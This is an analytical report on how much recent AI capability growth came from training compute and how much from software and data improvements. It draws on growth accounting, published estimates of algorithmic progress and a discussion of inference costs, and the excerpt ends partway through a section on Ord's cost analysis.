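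Smaller developers devote an even larger share of their compute spending to research. Epoch AI's figures for two Chinese companies in 2025 imply that research took 79% of compute spending at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai. Both had little revenue, so they had few customers to serve.

Final training runs use a small part of research compute, so the largest run can stay the same size while the total keeps growing. Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute and uses 20 for its largest training run and 80 for experiments. The next year it has 400 units, but it still uses 20 for the largest run and puts the other 380 into experiments. If the experiments lead to better methods, the new model will be more capable than the previous one with the same training compute.

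A developer may have good reasons to limit the size of its final training run. A larger model costs more each time someone uses it, and experiments may add more capability per dollar than a longer final run. OpenAI seems to have made a similar choice with GPT-5, whose training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

A chip shortage probably didn't force the largest developers into such choices. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at peak speed. If OpenAI had run all the computing capacity it had at the end of 2025 for 100 days, at 40% of peak speed, it could have done about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A training run as large as Grok 4's would have used 8% of that.

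Whether one measures training compute or all research compute affects what seems to drive progress. In the example above, someone who compared capability with training compute would conclude that AI had improved without more compute, while someone who used research compute might credit its fourfold increase with the whole improvement. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, which would not hold in such a year.

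### What developers keep private

The most important missing figure is the training compute of closed models released in 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's recent Claude models. Epoch AI already had little data on closed models released after early 2025. If the compute used in the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. If developers put their additional compute into experiments instead, the largest run could still be near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, and outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

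Anthropic's prospectus contains detailed accounts but limited information about compute. The company treats compute as a single resource shared across all its work and does not disclose how it divides that resource between training, research and customers. Tom's Hardware notes that the filing also omits the power capacity and the share of each type of chip. Converting Anthropic's dollars into compute therefore requires assumptions about chips and prices, much like those that Whitfill and colleagues made for OpenAI.

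Google and Meta are harder to assess because they own large numbers of chips and don't say how many their AI labs use. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which is too wide to tell whether Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI. OpenAI's total leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which Epoch AI thinks could add around 25%.

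Outsiders know far more about what developers spent in 2026 than about how much compute went into any particular model. They can therefore compare the year's capability gains with spending, but not with the compute used to train each model.

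## How much of the gain came from compute and how much from better software?

Compute and better software have probably each contributed roughly half of the recent growth in AI capability. Training compute for the leading language models grew about fivefold a year, a fairly solid figure. Software progress is much less certain, with the main estimates ranging from 2.5-fold to 60-fold a year. Compute's share of the gain would be 64% under the lowest of these estimates and 28% under the highest.

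### How growth accounting works

Economists use growth accounting to divide a country's growth among labour, capital and technology. The method suits AI because effective compute is training compute times software efficiency, and logarithms turn this product into a sum:

ln(growth in effective compute) = ln(growth in training compute) + ln(growth in software efficiency)

If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. The natural logarithms of these growth factors are 1.61 for compute and 1.10 for software, so compute accounts for 1.61 / 2.71, or 59%, of the growth. If software efficiency grows tenfold instead, effective compute grows 50-fold and compute's share is 1.61 / 3.91, or 41%.

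The same shares apply to capability if every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to a capability index, whether it comes from chips or methods. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14.5 points a year. If software improves threefold a year, compute accounts for 8.6 of those points and software for 5.9. If software improves tenfold a year, compute accounts for 6.0 and software for 8.5.

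The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives yearly growth of fivefold for compute and two- to sixfold for software, so compute accounts for between 47% and 70% of the combined gain.

Researchers cannot observe software efficiency directly, so they usually infer it from the rise in capability that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that capital and labour do not explain and that economists attribute to technology. The residual also includes any errors in the other figures. If training compute really grew sixfold a year but the records show fivefold, the estimate of software progress will be too high by a factor of 1.2 a year.

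### Two ways to estimate software progress

One approach is to pick a benchmark score and track the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. A drop from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP over two years, for example, is a tenfold reduction, or about 3.2-fold a year.

This approach assumes little about how compute relates to capability, but few models set records, so one unusual pair can dominate the result. In an extreme case from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, a fivefold monthly gain would be about 240 million-fold. Comparing models released further apart gives a more believable figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Epoch AI estimates from this gap that software progress is two- to fivefold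 a year.

The other approach fits an equation to many models at once. A simple version is

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is how much capability a given increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year and k stays the same, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

Fitting an equation uses more data, but the answer will be wrong if the equation is wrong. Many such models assume that all developers have equally good software at any given date, or that a new method helps small and large training runs equally. Both assumptions are doubtful and could distort the estimates considerably.

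### From threefold to sixtyfold

The threefold-a-year figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's error in predicting standard collections of English text. The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold reduction a year (1.8 to 6.4). A recalculation on updated data widened the yearly interval to between 1.5 and 64.

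Ho and colleagues also divided the gain from 2014 to 2023 between compute and software. Physical compute grew about a million-fold, and better software had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000, so they attributed 58% of the gain to compute. However, the 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, because no efficiency gain in their data reaches even 10,000-fold.

The study also used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. By this measure, compute produced 60% to 95% of the improvement, and its share grew over time. Larger models and datasets accounted for 67% of the improvement from a 2012 network to an early Transformer in 2018, and 93% from that Transformer to GPT-3. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns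 to predict text.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives a newer estimate of about sixfold a year. It applies the equation above to index scores for 179 models, based on 38 benchmarks. To find k, it compares models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family. Models of the same generation share data and methods, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, the most capable of their time. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 5.9. The best models gained 0.55 points a year overall on the same scale, so software supplied a little over half.

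The weak point is k, which rests on just 12 models.

| Llama generation used to find k | k | Software progress per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Extra compute seems to have improved capability less in the Llama 3.1 models, so software would account for more of the overall rise. The 2025 study doesn't explain the difference and treats the Llama 3.1 result as less reliable. As a check, it measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell. The central estimate was tenfold a year, but individual comparisons ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

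The highest widely used estimate relies entirely on fixed scores. It comes from fitting a separate line for each of several capability levels, using models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI lists the median as 16-fold a year, while a weighted average of the lines gives about 60-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites 60-fold as the top of its range for software progress.

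This result changed little in a rerun without Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The average fell only from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Critics had objected that a few inefficient models drove the result, particularly these two, which many people think used a lot of compute for what they could do. If an inefficient model is the first to reach some score, the next model to match it looks like a great advance in software. Grok 3, for example, was the first in the data to reach one of the levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. The spread between capability levels is more worrying, since one level gave a rate of about 30,000-fold a year.

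Even if the estimate is right, it measures catch-up, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for old capabilities but doesn't let a developer reach new ones with the same compute. Progress at the frontier matters more for forecasts of AI that outperforms every engineer.

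*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of software progress into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate measures the compute needed to run models rather than train them, so the pooled rate is only partly comparable with the other figures in this section. The lowest estimate, about 1.1-fold a year, counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. The highest is 3.2-fold.

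For METR's time horizon, Tadepalli attributes 46% of the gain to software, a figure he takes from Whitfill and colleagues, and the remaining 54% to compute. His range for software is 31% to 71%, so the split is about as uncertain on this measure as on any other.

Anson Ho, first author on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, gave Epoch AI his personal best guess in February 2026: software progress of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. His guess is higher than most of the formal estimates, partly because it covers all stages of training. He describes the evidence as shoddy and says his guess might be different on another day.

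The table below gives compute's share at each central estimate, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Estimate | Software progress per year | Range | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 64% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 47% |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 41% |
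| Catch-up, median | 16-fold | 2 to 200 | 37% |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 to 200 | 28% |

The ranges differ in kind. The 2024 range is a 95% interval, and the 2025 range spans the intervals for the Llama generations. Anson Ho's range and the catch-up range are 80% intervals that reflect personal judgment. The catch-up interval is for an overall guess of 20-fold, which takes other evidence into account.

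Compute's share varies less than the estimates of software progress because it depends on their logarithms. Raising the estimated yearly efficiency gain from threefold to tenfold lowers compute's share by only 18 percentage points. Across Anson Ho's 80% interval, compute's share ranges from 29% to 70%. Both compute and software therefore matter, but the range is too wide to show which matters more.

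### Why one study credits compute with 80% to 90%

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute a much larger role at the frontier. They collected training compute and test scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute that such models use while reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

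ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + date effect + developer effect + residual

The left side is the log-odds of the score. Under this equation, ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by 2.2, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%. The date effect measures software progress that all developers share, and the developer effect measures a company's lasting advantage in methods or data. The residual contains whatever is specific to a single model.

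Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Their estimates are 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the earliest part of their data, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the latest part. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half remains unexplained.

None of these percentages measures compute's share of progress over time. Suppose an index gains 5 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. Two developers use the same methods, but one has 100 times as much compute, so their models score 100 and 110. Over the next year, both developers increase their compute fivefold and adopt methods ten times as efficient, which raises the scores to 108.5 and 118.5. Compute explains the whole 10-point difference between the developers in both years, but software produced 59% of each developer's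 8.5-point gain.

Mertens and colleagues also calculate the change over time, and compute dominates there too. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the log-odds of the score rose by 2.5:

| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Software progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |

The parts add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement, but this result depends heavily on the models used as the start and end points. The data list GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the compute of Grok 4's training run, which is the largest known. OpenAI has not published a figure, and the study relies on outside estimates for such models. If the estimate is too high, the equation attributes too much of the gain to compute and makes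 GPT-4.5 look inefficient, which would fit the large negative number in the last row. Llama 2 70B is also a weak starting point because GPT-4 was already available, was more capable and had used about 25 times as much compute.

The estimate changes if we start from GPT-4, which used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assume that GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4. Compute then grew 25-fold in about two years, which adds 1.1 to the log-odds. There is no developer effect because OpenAI made both models. If shared software progress still adds 0.7, compute accounts for 61% of the combined increase, close to the 59% from growth accounting.

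The estimate of shared software progress is also uncertain. Mertens and colleagues find that this progress reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between the earliest and latest parts of their data. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5-fold a year. But in their equation, the entire gain comes before mid-2024. When they use only the 122 models from major developers, the factor falls to about 2.2 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from no progress. The estimate also excludes improvements that a company keeps to itself. Developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in how efficiently they turn compute into scores, so private software progress may be large.

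The same study finds much larger software gains below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. A company that wants a cheap model of moderate ability therefore benefits far more from better software than the 80% to 90% figure suggests.

Other recent evidence suggests that the balance differs by subject. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score that developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to older models still described newer ones well, but in mathematics the limit kept rising.

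If software improved tenfold a year, the limits on all six should have risen, unless the best scores were already near the maximum. Mathematics is also where reinforcement learning works best, so perhaps much of the recent software progress has come from post-training in a few subjects like it.

### What the estimates leave out

Post-training is the biggest gap in the published estimates. It covers everything developers do to a model after pre-training, including reinforcement learning, and has become central to the best systems. Epoch AI notes that none of the estimates fully captures it, because developers reveal too little about how much compute it takes.

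The few available figures suggest large gains. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on tests of science and mathematics. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's gain at about sevenfold. These are one-off gains, so they don't give a yearly rate. Anthropic has informally suggested threefold a year for post-training, without giving its reasoning. If that is right and the gain multiplies with threefold yearly progress in pre-training, the total is ninefold a year, close to Anson Ho's best guess.

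Leaving out post-training can bias the estimated split between compute and software in either direction. An estimate based only on pre-training misses better post-training methods, so it understates software progress. But missing data on post-training compute leads to overstating software progress. Suppose two successive models each use 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, and the second uses another 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning. If the records include only pre-training, compute appears unchanged and the estimate attributes the whole improvement to software, although the developer doubled its training compute. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which the formula doesn't include.

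Distillation causes a similar error. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of that model's training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the saving looks like software progress even though it required the larger model. Developers can also train models specifically for benchmarks, which raises the measured rate of software progress without improving performance on real work as much.

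Epoch AI thinks that most software progress could come from cleaner, better-chosen and artificially generated training data rather than better algorithms. Such data can be expensive. Surge AI, a data supplier, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. So the progress that growth accounting attributes to software also depends on investment. A developer whose funding stopped growing would have to slow its purchases of data as well as chips.

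## Can software progress be separated from compute growth?

Researchers can partly separate software progress from the size of individual training runs, but nobody has yet separated it from the growth of developers' total compute. Growth accounting treats compute and software as independent, which assumes that software would keep improving at the same pace if compute stopped growing. If better methods help only in larger training runs, or if finding them takes more and more experiments, a spending slowdown would slow both compute growth and software progress. Compute's share of the gain, 59% when software improves threefold a year, would then understate how much of AI progress depends on compute.

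### Two trends that rise together

The effects of software and training compute on AI progress are hard to separate because both have grown year after year, leaving few cases in which one changed and the other did not. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14.5 points a year. Compute could account for all 14.5 points, or 8.6, or 4, with software accounting for the rest, and the scores would follow the same straight line.

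The splits imply different scores for models trained with unusually little compute for their time. A model trained with a tenth of the compute of the year's best model should score about 21 points lower if compute accounts for the whole yearly gain, 12 lower if it accounts for 8.6 points of it, and 6 lower if it accounts for 4. But this comparison works only if the low-compute model's developer has equally good software.

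Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that differences in the quality of developers' software can bias estimates of software progress in either direction. If companies with better engineers also train on more data, some of the gains from their engineering look like gains from scale, and software progress looks too slow. But a company with better methods may use less data because it can already beat its rivals, which makes scale look less useful than it is and software progress look too fast.

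Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, setting the true rate of software progress at 45% a year. The usual method gave an estimate of only 16.5% a year when developers with better software tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% a year when they tended to use less (a correlation of −0.5). Whitfill had to assume how much developers differ in the simulation, and the exact figures depend on that assumption.

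One comparison suggests that these estimates of software progress are too high. In experiments that hold methods fixed, a model's error falls as data grows, with an exponent of about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate of the same exponent is only about 0.04. A smaller exponent makes data look less useful and software more useful, and Whitfill calculates that their study may overstate the rate of software progress by a factor of nine. Correcting for this would reduce the rate from threefold a year to about 13% a year and raise compute's share of progress from 59% to 93%. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data.

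Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing models of different sizes from one family, which share the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found that 1% more training compute was associated with a time horizon about 0.45% longer. Time horizons have grown faster than this relationship would predict from the growth in training compute. The remaining growth implies software progress of about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold because the estimate is based on only two families.

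### Improvements that pay off at scale

Growth accounting also assumes that a new method multiplies efficiency by the same factor in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with old and new methods, and found that most of the efficiency gain came from improvements whose benefit grows with training compute.

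Researchers started with a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error in predicting text.

| Newer component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Function applied inside each layer (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17-fold |
| Way of representing word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44-fold |
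| Rescaling signals before each step instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| Rule for updating the model during training (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.87-fold |
| Schedule for the size of those updates | under 1.05-fold |

The gains from individual components were small, and they overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer with four older components at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.43 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. The reason may be that an older component works worse alongside modern ones than in its original design, in which case testing components one at a time would exaggerate what each contributed.

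The comparison with the older LSTM design gave a very different result. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach the same error. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 26 times as much. The fitted curves have the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the error, 1.9 is the part of it that no model can remove, C is training compute, A is a constant and α sets how fast the error falls. In a revised version of the study, α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, which means that each tenfold increase in its compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. The retro Transformer's α is 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the changes made since 2017 help about equally at every scale tested.

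The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. OpenAI's 2020 scaling study recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind study known as Chinchilla found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from Chinchilla's published formula rather than by training models. The 2020 rule wasted almost no compute at around 10²⁰ FLOP but nearly 90% of it in the largest runs they considered.

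The total gain over the LSTM is 21,400-fold when extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2025. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla correction for a factor of nearly 10. Together they make up 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For 2012 to 2023, the same method gives a 6,930-fold gain, about a third of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues found for roughly the same period. Ho and colleagues attributed only about 20% of the total gain to the Transformer.

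If this is right, much of what growth accounting counts as software progress came from using more compute with the Transformer, which was invented in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that differ only in size. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a slightly simpler Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have grown 155-fold from 2017 to 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers.

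The main weakness is the extrapolation. The Transformer experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷, so the result for 10²³ is at least five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and small errors in the slopes can change it greatly. The revised study estimates the total for 2023 at 3,360-fold, but changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction gives a range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The finding that two changes dominate is more robust, since it held under all these variations. A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs.

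Other improvements may depend on scale too. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and in both the gain kept growing with compute. Nobody has measured how far reinforcement learning depends on scale. Forethought suspects it does, because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from rewards. The benefit of filtering training text may instead shrink as compute grows.

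Some engineering gains could count as either compute or software. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay whose author admits to having no experience of training language models, gives the example of a developer whose chips run at 60% of their peak speed. The developer buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40%. Its engineers then restore the rate to 60%. Recording this as a 1.5-fold software gain while also counting the new chips in full would count the same improvement twice. The essay's guess is that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have contributed less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

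### Software progress needs experiments

Even improvements that help equally at every scale may depend on compute, because researchers need experiments to find them. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Researchers therefore need large experiments to tell which ideas work.

Whitfill and colleagues describe this process with a standard equation from the economics of growth:

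dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, E is experimental compute and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments speed up research, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β

If E^λ grows faster than A^β, software progress speeds up, which makes A^β grow faster in turn. If it grows more slowly, progress slows down. The growth rate therefore settles at the level where the two grow equally fast:

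growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

In this steady state, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to that of experimental compute. Suppose training and experimental compute both grow fivefold a year and software efficiency grows threefold. The logarithmic growth rates are then 1.61 for compute and 1.10 for software, so λ/β is 0.68. Halving the logarithmic growth rate of all compute also halves the rates for software and effective compute. Compute then grows 2.2-fold a year, software 1.7-fold and effective compute 3.9-fold instead of 15-fold.

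Growth accounting would still attribute 59% of the gain to compute and 41% to software. But in this model software improves only because experimental compute keeps growing, so compute ultimately accounts for nearly 100% of the gain. Both figures for compute can be correct, because the 59% covers only the direct contribution of larger training runs, while the figure near 100% also includes compute's contribution through research. The second figure matters more for forecasting what happens when spending slows.

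Software would keep improving after compute stopped growing, but more slowly each year. If experimental compute stayed constant and β were 1, efficiency would rise 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. The total gain over three years would be 4.3-fold, compared with 27-fold on the old trend.

Compute's share is below 100% because research also needs people. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and assume that staff grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% if compute drove all of it, which implies that compute drives about 90%. Labour contributes little despite its large weight because staff grows much more slowly than compute, and because compute also raises capability directly through larger training runs.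 Developers pay their staff and buy their chips with the same investors' money, so a loss of funding would probably slow both. AI systems that do research could change this calculation, since their labour can grow much faster than a company's staff.

The result near 100% follows largely from treating experimental compute as the only input. Historical data cannot confirm this assumption, because the number of researchers, experimental compute and spending on data all grew over the same years. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise. With threefold software progress, 59% and 100% are best treated as the ends of a range. Compute's share depends on how much progress a research team could make with a fixed supply of chips.

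### Data that money buys

Better data raises the same difficulty, since it often costs money. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) contrasts Llama 2, which was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Benchmarks don't test recall of obscure forum posts from 2008, where Llama 2 may well be better.

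*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, measures the separate effects of better data and better training recipes. It took a public recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

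The researchers compared the oldest recipe and data directly with the newest and found that efficiency had improved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the improvements overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. The 1.57-fold annual rate is well below threefold, partly because the runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale. Data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to also learn from mediocre text. The researchers think the better recipes mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit that a comparison at fixed compute can't measure.

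*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* also gives data the largest role in its rough breakdown of falling training costs. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while the recent nanochat project matches it for $73, about 600 times less. The essay's guess is that better data contributed a factor of 8, cheaper hardware 6, learning algorithms 5 and engineering 2.5.

Some of this data was inexpensive. The newer collections in the experiment come mostly from the same public web crawl, and the gain came from better filtering. But there is a limit to how much developers can gain by filtering a fixed supply of text. They now also pay experts to write examples and contractors to build training environments, which are practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

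The effect of a spending slowdown on software progress depends partly on how much of that progress requires buying more data each year. Suppose software improves threefold a year and half of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, requires these growing purchases. If compute grows fivefold a year, about 80% of all progress would then depend on rising spending, 59% through training compute and 20% through data, even if research needed no additional experiments. The total would be closer to 59% if developers got most of the data gain from filtering and from text generated by their own models, though generating text also takes compute.

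### Where capability rose without larger training runs

The best evidence that software can improve without compute growth comes from models that did more with less training compute. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier, but probably took less compute to train. Growth accounting applied to this pair alone would give compute a negative share of the improvement.

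The pattern extends beyond one company, since capabilities in general rose in a year when training compute grew little. Scale-dependent improvements explain this poorly, because they add gains only when training runs get larger. Epoch AI thinks better data explains the rise more easily.

These cases are strong evidence that capability doesn't depend only on the size of the largest training run, but much weaker evidence that it can rise without more compute of any kind. OpenAI's total compute was growing about fourfold a year, so additional experiments may have reduced the size of the final run GPT-5 needed. Larger models may also have helped to train smaller ones. Epoch AI sees some chance that OpenAI made its reasoning model o3 partly by distilling GPT-4.5, in which case GPT-4.5's compute also contributed to o3.

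A developer with few chips would be a better test, and the Chinese company DeepSeek comes close. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes DeepSeek's strong results on limited hardware to better algorithms, which suggests that good research doesn't need the most compute. But DeepSeek's most effective changes work best at scale, and it could also learn from the published work of richer competitors.

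Epoch AI also concluded that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop the biggest past advances. A critic replying to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* objects that the three largest advances it identifies all began at tiny scale. Both may be partly right, since someone can find an idea with little compute and still need large experiments to refine it. If small-scale discovery is common, a spending slowdown would hurt research less than the equation implies, but developers would still need large training runs to get the full benefit of ideas that depend on scale.

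### Experiments that would settle it

More data of the existing kind will not help much to separate the effects of compute and software while both keep rising together. Whitfill recommends assigning compute or algorithms at random, or finding an event that changed a developer's compute without affecting the quality of its software. A delayed chip delivery might qualify. The most useful experiments would vary one factor while holding the others fixed.

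| Experiment | Result if software progress is independent | Result if it depends on compute or spending |
|---|---|---|
| Train models with old and new methods at several scales, up to 10²² FLOP or more | The new methods' advantage stays constant | The advantage grows with scale |
| Give similar research teams different amounts of experimental compute | They find improvements at similar rates | Teams with more compute find many more |
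| Train the same model on cheap filtered text and on costly expert data | The results are similar | Costly data gives a large advantage |

The scaling experiment is the easiest to run. Gundlach and colleagues did their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. A run of 10²¹ FLOP, a thousand times their largest, would take one H100 about 700 hours at 40% of its peak speed. A full comparison needs dozens of such runs, with both the old and new methods carefully tuned, but a well-funded university group could afford it. The comparison should also include reinforcement learning, which neither their experiments nor the one on training data covered.

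Comparing research teams would give the most direct evidence of what happens when spending slows, but this experiment is the hardest to do well. The teams would need months to find improvements, and someone would then have to test their ideas in large training runs. Only the leading developers have enough researchers and chips to do this at a realistic scale. They already ration compute among their teams, so their internal records may contain some of this evidence.

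## Do the newest results depend on spending more per task?

Record results on a fixed test cost several times more each year, so some recent progress depends on spending more per task. But AI bills also grow because tasks get longer, and the price of an ability falls quickly after a model first demonstrates it. High costs are therefore more likely to delay the use of new abilities than to delay their first demonstration.

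These costs are mostly for inference. A developer pays to train a model once and can spread that cost over everyone who uses it, but inference costs money at every use. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each task needs $3 of inference. Over a billion tasks, the total is $4 per task, including $1 for training. Over ten billion tasks, training adds only 10 cents per task, but inference still adds $3. A larger training run can therefore improve a model at little cost per task if enough people use it, while longer reasoning costs every user more until prices fall.

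### What an hour of AI work costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tried to work out whether AI was becoming more or less expensive than the people it might replace. Over seven years, the size of models had grown 4,000-fold and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency also improved greatly, so these figures alone don't show how much the cost changed.

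Ord compares models by their hourly cost on tasks at the 50% time horizon. He couldn't calculate this from METR's total spending on each model, because METR lets models keep working until their results stop improving, and sometimes for much longer. Instead, he used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that plots each model's time horizon against spending per task. The line for humans is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The curves for AI models rise and then flatten.

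Ord marks two points on each curve. At the "sweet spot", the model's hourly cost is lowest, and beyond it the horizon grows proportionally less than spending. At the "saturation point", extra spending barely helps. He places this point where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%, and admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

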